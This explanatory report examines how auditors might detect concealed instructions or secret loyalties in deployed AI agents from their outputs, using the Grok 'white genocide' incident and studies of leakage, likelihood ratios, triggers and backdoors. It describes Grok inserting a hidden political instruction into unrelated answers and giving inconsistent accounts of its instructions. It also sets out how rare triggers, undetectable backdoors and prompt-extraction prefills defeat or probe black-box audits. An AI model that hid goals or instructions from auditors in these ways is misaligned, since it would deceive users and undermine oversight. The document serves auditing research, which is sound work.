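# Can auditors infer a deployed AI agent's concealed instructions from its ordinary outputs?

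## What the auditor sees and what there is to find

An AI agent runs on a language model and usually follows instructions that its users never see. The agent's operator, a company or government body, writes these instructions in a *system prompt*, a text that is placed before every conversation. Most of them are mundane, but an operator can also include a *concealed instruction*, one that the agent follows and the operator does not disclose. In an *output-only audit*, the auditor cannot open the operator's files or inspect the model and has only the agent's outputs to examine. How much such an audit can find depends on how strongly the concealed instruction affects the outputs and on what the auditor is allowed to send to the agent.

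The best-known public case began on 14 May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. A South African court had found the claim untrue that February. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, a baseball podcast asked for the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics, and Grok gave a figure, then immediately discussed attacks on white farmers. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject. In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025), she explained that she had concluded someone "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making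 nearly identical points.

xAI confirmed the suspicion late on Thursday. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, according to the company, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company promised to publish its system prompts from then on. It did not release the altered one: Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, wanted to analyse it and could not, because it had never become public.

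### How hidden text gets into an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "Henderson's season has been", the model might give "strong" a probability of 0.5 and "uneven" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The same question therefore gets different answers on different tries, which is why Golbeck found the sameness odd.

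The system prompt enters this process as more text. Write *s* for the system prompt, *x* for the user's message and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then

P(y | s, x) = P(y₁ | s, x) × P(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | s, x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

and *s* stands in every factor. A sentence about South Africa in *s* can shift the odds of a word in an answer about baseball. Any such dependence that an observer could use is *leakage*, whether or not a person reading the answer would notice it. The auditor ordinarily sees only the draws and has to work back to the probabilities.

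Language models are not guaranteed to follow their instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR for *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that they do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still only predicting the next word. Grok's replies in May fit that description. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes an answer about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in which Grok wrote, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real". But Grok's Henderson answer concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence of genocide per mainstream analyses". If the Kennedy answer described the instruction correctly, Grok did not follow it in the Henderson answer, and anyone who inferred the instruction from the Henderson answer would have concluded the opposite of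 what it said.

An agent has more hidden text than a chatbot, and more kinds of output. The model can write a tool call, which is a formatted request to search the web, edit a file or send a message. Software executes the request and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. For memory, the software saves notes from earlier sessions and adds them to that text later. Operators can also insert further text while the agent works. For example, Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI lets a user set a goal, then automatically injects prompts at the end of a turn to keep the agent working towards it.

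All this gives an auditor more to examine, since files and messages count as outputs too, but it also means that a strange result has more possible causes. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) classifies attacks by the part of the agent they reach, such as its tools, memory or planning, and includes attacks that arrive in what a tool returns. An agent that starts promoting a product may be following instructions from its operator or from a web page it has just read.

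### Prompt or weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training and shared by every conversation. A *covert goal* is an undisclosed aim that someone has trained into those weights, so it appears in no prompt. One kind of covert goal is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the *principal*, and nobody discloses this to operators, auditors or users. The operator may therefore be deceived too, which cannot happen with an instruction that the operator wrote. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models with such loyalties for testing.

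An altered prompt and altered weights are hard to tell apart from outputs alone. Answers depend on both, so an altered prompt on a clean model can in principle produce the same distribution of answers as a clean prompt on an altered model. When that happens, no amount of output can distinguish the two. In practice, people rely on circumstantial evidence. Before xAI had explained anything, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that he suspected the prompt because a change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make.

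The argument from relevance is the weaker of the two, because changes to the model itself can also make it bring up an unrelated subject. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude in which it had amplified the internal features that represent the Golden Gate Bridge. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this model brought up the bridge when users asked how to spend ten dollars, though no prompt told it to. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who also pointed to the system prompt, told 404 Media that clumsy fine-tuning (a short round of further training) could likewise make a model apply a new pattern everywhere. Timing is better evidence, because the behaviour came and went within about a day. But a company can also swap one set of weights for another, and it took xAI's statement to settle the matter.

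Two further incidents with Grok in July 2025 show how little outputs reveal about their cause. In one, the chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt and said the underlying model was not at fault, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In the other, users who asked Grok 4 "What do you think?" found it searching for Musk's opinions. xAI explained, in a statement Willison (2025) reproduces, that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, since xAI had made it, searched for the company's view. The behavior looked exactly like the result of a concealed instruction to consult the owner. xAI then dealt with the problem by editing the prompt, so a fix to the prompt does not show that the prompt caused the behavior.

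Instructions and goals also differ in when they take effect. The May instruction affected replies on almost any subject. In February, xAI had reversed another prompt change, which kept Grok from using sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported the company's account that an employee had made the change without approval. That instruction had a *trigger*, a condition that must hold before the hidden text matters, which in this case was the topic. Someone who asked Grok about baseball that month had no reason to notice anything. In the notation above, P(y | s, x) for a baseball question is nearly the same with and without the extra sentence, and if the two were exactly equal, even a million answers about baseball would give no evidence of the instruction.

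Covert goals divide in a similar way. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes loyalties that a password activates from loyalties that the model pursues continuously, using its own judgement of the situation. Even a continuously pursued loyalty is not always visible, because a model that favours a particular company has little opportunity to show it while correcting someone's French.

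### What the auditor can get hold of

Auditors differ a good deal in what they can do with an agent. The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Access | What the auditor does | Output-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from others | Reads answers that users have posted or passed on | Yes |
| Ordinary queries | Sends normal requests and repeats them at will | Yes |
| Extraction questions | Asks for the system prompt, or tries to trick the agent into reciting it | Yes, but the answers are not ordinary outputs |
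| Writing the start of the answer | Supplies the first words and lets the model continue | Yes, but the answers are not ordinary outputs |
| Token probabilities | Reads the numbers from which the software draws each token | No |
| Weights | Inspects, runs and retrains the model itself | No |

Posted transcripts are free to collect but are the weakest evidence, because people post the replies that surprise them and nobody counts the dull ones. They are also hard to check. In Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025), published on the day of the incident, reporters found that several of Grok's posts had already disappeared from the site, and they could not immediately verify the screenshots that users were sharing. The article also describes users sharing such exchanges "over the past few days". Taken literally, this means the behaviour began before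 the time xAI later gave for the change, but an auditor cannot tell which account is right from deleted posts and unverified screenshots.

With ordinary queries, the auditor chooses the question and can ask it many times. This is usually called *black-box access*, a term that also covers extraction questions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the weakest form of access to a trained model and the minimum an auditor should have. It argues that auditors can test a machine repeatedly in a way they can't test a firm's human recruiters, and that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee covers only the version the operator was serving at the time and the inputs the auditor sent, which may not include a trigger.

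Because a model continues whatever text it has, an auditor who starts its reply with "My instructions are as follows:" makes it more likely to recite instructions and less likely to refuse. The auditor still sees only text. Public chat windows seldom let users write the start of a reply, though, and someone auditing another organisation's agent may have to do without this control.

Token probabilities go beyond ordinary output, because the system computes them but the finished answer does not contain them. An auditor who can see them gets from one query the odds that would otherwise have to be estimated from many repeated answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class them as grey-box access, between black-box querying and white-box access, which includes weights and internal activations. They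 also note that companies have reason to be wary of releasing the probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

An auditor could skip the whole table by being shown the prompt. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for documentation, data and deployment details, and a system prompt fits that category. An auditor who gets the prompt by agreement has to trust that it is the one in use. Formal audit schemes assume some cooperation of this kind. Even the lowest of the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes several versions of the model, a choice of system settings and some non-public information. An outsider examining someone else's deployed agent has none of these, and so has less access than the lowest level provides.

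### Four different findings

An audit of this kind can produce four findings that are easy to confuse. The auditor may find that an undisclosed instruction or goal is affecting the outputs, or that the distribution of outputs has changed since an earlier sample. They may also identify which candidate on a list they prepared beforehand is present, or recover what the instruction says.

None of these implies another. Operators often revise prompts, mostly for routine reasons. Platformer, for example, mentions a line in Claude's 17,000-word system prompt that corrects the model's outdated knowledge of who is president. Kröger and Barkett caution that even a typo in the prompt can trigger a test for change. Conversely, an instruction present since launch produces no change to detect. And a test that picks the best match from a list of candidates cannot identify the true instruction if it is not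 on the list.

Grok's users established beyond reasonable doubt that the chatbot's answers had changed. They already had a *reference*, since they knew how it had answered the day before. The change was good evidence that something was hidden, though botched fine-tuning was the main rival explanation. Their set of candidates was incomplete, because the experts chose only between prompt and training as the mechanism, and nobody had a list of possible wordings to test.

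Users knew the instruction's topic but little else about what it said. Grok's statements about it were weaker evidence than they seemed. On Wednesday, its replies described an instruction to address the subject. On Thursday morning, when CNBC asked again, the chatbot denied that anyone had programmed it to do so. CNBC also noticed that the earlier replies cited X posts and news reports about the episode. Some of the apparent confessions may therefore have repeated public guesses that the chatbot had found online. Grok also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a text of the supposed change, but without the real prompt, no one can tell whether that text was copied or invented.

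Nearly everything about the case favoured the observers. The instruction was active on almost every question, its subject was rare and conspicuous, Grok answered in public, and the operator admitted what had happened within two days. Platformer expected later interventions to be subtler and more relevant to the question. Reading alone is a poor way to detect those. As Kröger and Barkett point out, a shift in framing can influence people who do not notice it, and a reader who does notice a difference cannot easily tell a new instruction from random variation. They therefore turned to a statistical test, which they tried on a Grok 4 prompt among others. Grok's users in May 2025 did not need one, because a paragraph on farm murders would almost never appear by chance in a reply to a question about a shortstop. If the instruction had only made Grok a little more likely to call some politician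 "controversial", users could have learned almost nothing from a single reply containing that word.

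## How much evidence one output can carry

Suppose Grok normally uses the word "controversial" in 2% of its replies about some politician, and a concealed instruction raises this to 3%. A reply containing the word is then 1.5 times as probable with the instruction as without it. Suppose also that a reply about baseball turns to attacks on white farmers, and that the probability of this was one half under the May instruction and one in a million otherwise. That reply is 500,000 times as probable with the instruction as without it. The numbers 1.5 and 500,000 are *likelihood ratios*, the standard measure of how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another.

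In general, let S stand for the hidden instruction, with S = s₁ if the system prompt contains it and S = s₀ if it does not. The agent's output Y to a request x is a random draw from the distribution P(Y | x, S). For an output y that the auditor has actually seen, the likelihood ratio is

Λ(y) = P(y | x, s₁) / P(y | x, s₀)

A ratio above 1 is evidence for the instruction, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence. The auditor multiplies the ratio by their odds from before they saw the output to get the new odds that the instruction is present. An auditor who starts at odds of 1 to 100 and finds a ratio of 20 ends at 1 to 5. When hidden instructions are rare, the agent can therefore still be more likely not to have one, even after the output counts as evidence for one.

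Ratios from separate conversations multiply, so their logarithms add:

ln Λ(y₁, …, yₙ) = ln Λ(y₁) + … + ln Λ(yₙ)

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and a ratio of 20 to 1 is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Each reply that contains "controversial" adds 0.41 nats, and each reply without it subtracts 0.01. Adding these values is valid only if the outputs are independent once S is fixed, so that no answer affects the next. Fresh conversations normally meet this condition, but an agent that saves notes between sessions may not. The total is also misleading if it covers only the replies that users chose to post.

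The tokens in an answer depend on each other, but the logarithms still add because the answer's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A long answer therefore usually carries more evidence than a short one.

A threshold of 20 to 1 also limits false alarms. When the instruction is absent, the likelihood ratio averages 1 over all possible outputs, because weighting P(y | x, s₁) / P(y | x, s₀) by P(y | x, s₀) and summing over y leaves the sum of P(y | x, s₁), which is 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20. The limit holds even if the auditor checks the running ratio after every answer and stops as soon as it is high enough, which would raise the false-alarm rate of most ordinary statistical tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems,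 using a sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. The auditor raises the alarm when the running ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. The false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that the test flags, is then at most α.

### The average evidence in an answer

Before collecting anything, an auditor would like to know how many answers the job will take. The relevant quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which is the average log likelihood ratio when the instruction is really there. Writing P₁ and P₀ for the distributions with and without the instruction,

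D(P₁ ‖ P₀) = Σ P₁(y) ln [P₁(y) / P₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The order matters: D(P₀ ‖ P₁) is the average evidence *against* the instruction when it is absent, and the two numbers generally differ.

For an auditor who records only whether "controversial" appears, the divergence is 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.02) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.98), or about 0.0022 nats per reply. At that rate, the auditor needs about 1,350 replies to accumulate 3 nats.

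A different request can yield far more evidence. *SLICE* (2026) studies how to catch a provider that advertises one language model but secretly answers some queries with a cheaper one. It uses prompts that ask for random output, because language models are bad at producing it and each has its own consistent biases. In 28,000 replies per model and prompt, each model's most common reply was one that the other almost never gave, so a single reply was strong evidence of which model had answered. Telling two models apart is easier than telling whether one model has an extra sentence in its prompt, but an auditor who can choose the request should still look for one where the two hypotheses predict different replies.

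Ordinary conversation falls between these cases. Lamerton and Roger trained a model to be secretly loyal to a politician, and on ordinary chat it diverged from the original model by about 0.0043 nats per token. A 300-token answer therefore carries about 300 × 0.0043 ≈ 1.3 nats. Two answers give 2.6 nats on average, or about 13 to 1, and three give 3.9, or about 48 to 1. So it takes roughly three everyday answers, on subjects unrelated to the politician, to pass 20 to 1.

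These figures are averages, and individual answers vary widely. If the shift is small at every token, the total is roughly bell-shaped, with a variance of twice its mean. The auditor then has only about a 60% chance of being past 20 to 1 after three answers, and needs eight or nine for a 95% chance. The 0.0043 is also slightly rough. Lamerton and Roger computed D(original ‖ trained), and an auditor facing the trained model needs the reverse, although the two are nearly equal when the shift is small. Lamerton and Roger also measured it along existing chatbot responses, and the trained model's own answers could drift further from the original. These caveats don't change the order of magnitude, and the whole answer still carries hundreds of times as much evidence as one telltale word.

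### Getting hold of both distributions

Three answers seem like very few, but Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits found nothing when the auditor did not know the politician's name. The calculation assumes that someone can compute P₁(y) and P₀(y) for any answer y, but an output-only auditor has only the text of the answers, not these functions.

An auditor can sometimes reconstruct both a secret and the prompt that contains it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) describes how in the form of a game. A challenger picks a model and a hidden text c. The other player, called the adversary because the paper is concerned with stolen secrets, tries to answer a yes-or-no question about c. In an audit, the question might be whether c includes an instruction to recommend a certain brand. The question is written as a *predicate* φ, with φ(c) = 1 for yes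 and φ(c) = 0 for no. The adversary sends k requests from a permitted set, reads the k answers and guesses φ(c). The adversary's accuracy is the probability that this guess is correct.

The best strategy has two phases:

1. In the estimation phase, before approaching the target, the auditor writes hidden texts of their own, some with the instruction and some without. They run the same public model on these texts, send it requests and collect the answers. They know which answers came from which kind of text, because they wrote the texts, and can estimate P(answer | request, φ = 1) and P(answer | request, φ = 0).
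2. In the inference phase, they send k requests to the target. They multiply the estimated probabilities of the k answers, once for φ = 1 and once for φ = 0, and choose whichever product is larger.

Comparing the products is the same as checking whether the likelihood ratio exceeds 1, which is the right rule if yes and no were equally likely at the start.

In the estimation phase, an auditor cannot find an answer's probability by counting, because a 300-token answer almost never occurs twice. Fairoze and colleagues instead train a small language model to read an answer and give a probability for each possible secret. If the training set contains equal numbers of answers from the two kinds of hidden text, the ratio of the classifier's two probabilities estimates Λ. A poor classifier loses evidence, as counting a single word does, and even a perfect one cannot extract more than the KL divergence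 allows. The method still recovered two-digit secrets without error from some commercial models' harmless answers.

The auditor must know beforehand which model the target runs on and what kind of text it might be hiding. They don't need the exact prompt, since classifiers that Fairoze and colleagues trained under one confidentiality instruction also worked under others, but they must know how many digits the secret has. Knowing the secret's form in advance is harder when the secret is an instruction, because an operator can phrase "recommend Acme" in countless ways and attach any number of conditions. The estimated distributions are averages over the phrasings that the auditor thought of.

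The game extends from one yes-or-no question to a list of m candidates, which ⌈log₂ m⌉ such questions are enough to separate. Ten questions can therefore separate 1,000 candidates. The list has to be finite, and Fairoze and colleagues leave secrets in free text to future work. Long lists of instructions also contain near-duplicates. "Recommend Acme" and "prefer Acme where possible" may produce almost the same answers, in which case the divergence between them is close to zero, even if both are far from the reference. The auditor might need only a few dozen answers to establish that the agent is promoting Acme, but many thousands to find out which instruction it was given.

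An auditor looking for a covert goal has no text to imitate. The second distribution comes from weights that only the developer holds, and an auditor who trains an imitation can't be sure it resembles the original. An outsider can therefore often hope to have at most one of the two distributions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) formalises this situation. The auditor can sample the reference model without limit and read its internal scores, while the target returns a single completion per call and charges for each one. With P₀ alone, the auditor can test whether the target behaves like the reference, but cannot compute the likelihood ratio for any particular alternative. The paper also specifies that test prompts should look like ordinary user traffic, since a dishonest provider could spot unusual ones and send them to the model it claims to serve. This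 is a drawback of requests for random numbers, which may be informative but are conspicuous.

### A difference is not yet a goal

Suppose the auditor somehow gets both distributions and the ratio reaches a million to one. All it says is that P₁ predicts the outputs a million times better than P₀. The truth may be neither. If the outputs really come from a third distribution Q, perhaps because the operator has made a routine revision to the prompt, the average log ratio per output is

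D(Q ‖ P₀) − D(Q ‖ P₁)

which is positive whenever P₁ happens to approximate Q better than P₀ does. The total then keeps growing, and with enough answers the auditor becomes as certain as they like of an instruction that does not exist. The 5% limit on false alarms gives no protection, because it assumes that an innocent agent follows P₀ exactly. I would be most worried about this with fine-tuned models, where any retraining, including a harmless round on cookery questions, moves the outputs away from the original.

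Looking at where two models differ may not help either. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports an attempt in which researchers ran each response through both models and calculated the KL divergence between their predictions at every token. They divided it by the combined entropy of the two distributions to discount places where both models were undecided. At high-scoring tokens, they sampled 20 short continuations from each model. In one example, one model put its formulas between double dollar signs and the other used single ones. In another, one model marked headings with hash signs and the other with bold type. The method found no differences in behaviour more interesting than these. Formatting differences are strong evidence that two models are not the same, but they don't show whom either model serves.

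### Rare triggers

If an instruction has a trigger and behaviour off the trigger is exactly unchanged, every ordinary answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and contributes zero nats of evidence. In practice the match may be imperfect. Lamerton and Roger's model, for example, left a trace of 0.0043 nats per token in chats unrelated to the trigger. But an auditor who cannot read such traces has to wait for the trigger itself.

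Suppose that one output in q meets the trigger, independently of the others. The chance that n outputs all miss it is (1 − 1/q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n/q). Setting this to 5% gives n = q ln 20, so an auditor needs about 3q outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that a trigger occurring once in 1,000 queries is first seen after 1,000 queries on average, but that a 95% chance of seeing it takes 2,996 queries and a 99% chance takes 4,606.

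Drug regulators use the same arithmetic in reverse. If none of n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this "rule of 3" and stresses that an unobserved effect may still exist. Likewise, 3,000 unremarkable answers can't rule out a trigger that fires once in 1,000 requests.

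One triggered answer is enough only if the auditor recognises it, as they would if it openly urged violence for a politician's benefit. If the triggered behaviour is subtle and the auditor needs to see it three times, they need about 6.3q outputs for a 95% chance of doing so, and more if they cannot tell which answers were triggered.

The value of q also depends on who sends the requests, so a trigger that is rare in an audit can be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a language model whose test set contains almost no toxic language, although some of its users write little else. An auditor can choose requests deliberately to look for triggers, but Srivastava proves that this does not help in the worst case, where triggers are scattered over the possible inputs as if at random and every new query has the same small chance of hitting one. Real triggers are often less arbitrary. The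 instruction xAI reversed in February 2025 concerned Musk, Trump and misinformation, and anyone who suspected favouritism towards the owner would have tried those subjects early.

A developer can use cryptography to make a trigger unguessable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it, and no feasible amount of querying will find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

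A later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), narrows the danger for auditors with much better access. It considers backdoors that an attacker installs solely through the labels on poisoned training examples. Training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same procedure to learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot choose a trigger condition that is easy to install but infeasible to reconstruct. But Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and a collection of inputs already sorted into triggers and non-triggers. An output-only auditor has neither, because they cannot see the weights or find even a first trigger.

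## Hidden text that shapes unrelated writing and numbers

An instruction without a trigger is in the prompt for every answer, even when it is irrelevant, and language models are poor at ignoring irrelevant text. For example, GPT-4o continued "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect *semantic leakage* in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, where a word in the prompt pulls the output towards its associations more strongly than ordinary usage would justify.

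To measure this effect, they wrote 109 prompts that each contained such a word and paired each with a control prompt that lacked it. For example, "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" was paired with "His favorite food is". They checked which continuation was closer in meaning to the extra word. If the word had no influence, the continuation of the full prompt would be closer half the time. Across 13 models, it was closer in 61% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Two annotators who did not know the purpose of the experiment also saw the effect. It also appeared in longer texts. GPT-4o set a story about a child called Coral in a seaside town with crabs and dolphins, and it suggested blueberry pancakes when a user wanted a recipe for a blue pan.

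These prompts contained no instruction to keep the word secret, though an operator with something to conceal might include one. Two 2026 studies added that instruction, one with secret words and the other with secret numbers.

### A secret word in a story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) put a secret word in a model's system prompt, told the model not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. They used fifteen words, some concrete ("violin"), some abstract ("patience") and some plain ("invoice"). In a fresh conversation, the same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that belonged to a given word, so guessing would score 50%.

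Fifteen stories make 105 pairs. Holtzman and West asked about both words in each pair and showed the stories in both orders, which gives 420 answers per model. The order matters because some models choose the story in one position more often. DeepSeek V3.2 chose the first story 76% of the time when it was shown only one order. With both orders, a reader that always picks the first story scores exactly 50%.

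In a separate test, the reader saw one story and had up to 20 guesses at the exact word. The table gives the results of both tests. The middle column shows the results when a stricter instruction told the writer to avoid any theme, image or word that someone could associate with the secret.

| Model | Matched correctly, told not to reveal the word | Matched correctly, told to avoid all associations | Exact word named, told not to reveal it |
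|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

None of the stories contained the secret word, but some strongly hinted at it. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens, and the reader named the word on its first guess. When the secret was "cactus", Opus wrote about a heroine who returns to Arizona, to a greenhouse of succulents, and the reader needed nine guesses.

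Each story appears in 56 of the 420 answers, so the answers are not independent. Holtzman and West's significance tests treat them as if they were, which overstates the certainty. For GPT-5.4, the reader matched "entropy" correctly every time and "justice" 86% of the time, but "copper" only 4% of the time and "bracket" never. If the fifteen words' scores typically differ from their average by about 35 points, a guess based on these extremes, the average has a standard error of about 9 points. GPT-5.4's average of 41.9% is then not clearly below 50%, while Llama's 79.3% is still clearly above it. GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% on two other word lists, at 41.0% and 32.6%, so the dip may be real.

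Holtzman and West tested whether models succeed only by recognising their own habits. They gave all five main models' stories to the same two readers, Opus and DeepSeek. Opus matched 86.7% of DeepSeek's stories, more than DeepSeek itself did. The stories therefore contain a signal that other models can detect, and an auditor gains by using a stronger reader. Neither reader matched more than 50% of GPT-5.4's stories.

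In all these matching tests, the reader knows which word to look for. Holtzman and West also ran what they call a detection test, in which only one of the two stories was written with a secret word, and Opus scored 80.2%. But the prompt in their appendix also names the word, so the test measures whether a reader can confirm a suspected word. It doesn't show whether a reader with no word in mind could tell that something was hidden. The guessing game is the only test that doesn't give readers the word, and they succeeded in 45 of its 210 trials.

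### Why avoidance is also a signal

Under the stricter instruction, every model except DeepSeek scored far below 50%. A model with no trace of the secret in its writing would score about 50%, so the secret was still affecting what these models wrote. Suppose one story comes from a model avoiding "patience" and the other from a model avoiding "violin". Opus, hiding "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate, drives at over ninety and destroys a desk. The model hiding "violin" was not avoiding patience, so a reader who looks for the more patient story picks the wrong one.

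If the auditor knows that a reader reliably picks the wrong story, reversing the reader's choices raises GPT-5.4's figure from 8.8% to 91.2%. A reversed choice then favours the right story by a likelihood ratio of about 10 to 1, compared with about 4 to 1 for an ordinary choice on Llama's stories. The stricter instruction made GPT-5.4's secrets easier to match.

The auditor does need to know which way to read the answers, which depends on the wording of an instruction they have not seen. When Holtzman and West told the reader to look for conspicuous absences, the score rose from 25.0% to 59.5% on Opus's stories and from 30.3% to 69.8% on Grok's, but reached only 34.3% on Sonnet's. An auditor could do better by including several such instructions in the estimation phase and checking which direction each one produces.

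Avoidance reduced exact naming of the secret word from 45 of 210 trials to 2. A story about a man in a rage suggests that the secret is not "anger", but it doesn't help a reader choose between "patience", "tea", "harvest" and thousands of other words.

Several outputs from the same prompt can help narrow down the possible secrets. When Sonnet had to avoid associations with its secret word, it wrote about lighthouse keepers in 10 or 11 of its 15 attempts, for secrets as unrelated as "copper" and "entropy". The story that hid "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. If we assume that Sonnet never writes about a lighthouse when that is the secret, these counts make a story without one at least 3.5 times as probable under "lighthouse" as under another secret. Five such stories in a row would be more than 500 times as probable. To notice this, however, the auditor must already know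 that Sonnet usually writes about lighthouses under such an instruction, which requires a reference for comparison.

### Noise, model size and kind of text

Holtzman and West suggest that a single word can noticeably affect a story, despite all the other influences on it, because models have too little randomness of their own to hide the effect. A story requires dozens of choices about setting, characters and events. When a model is about equally likely to choose an office or an orchestra as the setting, the slight influence of "violin" is enough to make it choose the orchestra.

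In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10, 1,500 times each. The base model, trained only to predict text, came fairly close to an even spread, while the versions further trained to be helpful assistants strongly favored 7. This result supports part of the explanation, but nobody has shown that adding randomness would hide a secret word.

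Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama 3.1 8B to describe scenes without mentioning a given thing, such as an arctic landscape without a polar bear. The model left the thing out, but simple classifiers could still detect the forbidden concept in its internal activations. Its descriptions were also slightly closer to the concept than those it wrote when nothing was forbidden. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which means that if an auditor compared one description of each kind, the one written under the prohibition would be closer to the concept about 59 times in 100, so the auditor would need many answers to detect the effect.

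*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found that in most of nine open models, an instruction not to mention a word made that word itself more likely immediately afterwards.

Leakage seems to depend heavily on model size. In Holtzman and West's test, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) showed no leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Larger models may attend more closely to the system prompt and vary their stories more, which gives a secret more chances to show.

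But the two fixed readers saw only the five main models' stories, and in the other tests each model normally read its own. A small model may score 50% because it reads badly, even if its stories contain the signal. Ramnauth and Scassellati measured their slight shift in Llama 3.1 8B, which showed no detectable leakage in Holtzman and West's tests, though they used scenes where the forbidden thing would naturally appear. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, used separate software to judge similarity and found semantic leakage in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. The smallest model usually leaked least, but the 3-billion model often leaked more than the 7-billion one, largely because it kept repeating the colour in the prompt. So leakage probably does rise with size, but the sudden jump in Holtzman and West's figures may be partly due to differences in how well the models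 read.

The kind of text also makes a difference:

- Long jokes with an elaborate set-up leaked about as much as stories for Sonnet and somewhat less for DeepSeek, with weaker results elsewhere.
- Five-paragraph essays on a free topic leaked only for Llama, at 71.4%. It wrote about live music when its word was "violin".
- Short jokes gave scores between 46% and 55%, which is what guessing would produce.

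The short jokes didn't reveal the secret words because the models kept telling the same jokes. For 11 of the 15 secrets, Opus joked that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. For the other four, it told a joke about a library. Opus also told the library joke all 15 times when it had no secret, so an auditor could have inferred from the atoms joke that the system prompt was different, but not what the word was. The change in jokes may have nothing to do with secrecy, since the prompt without a secret also differed in calling the model a creative writer.

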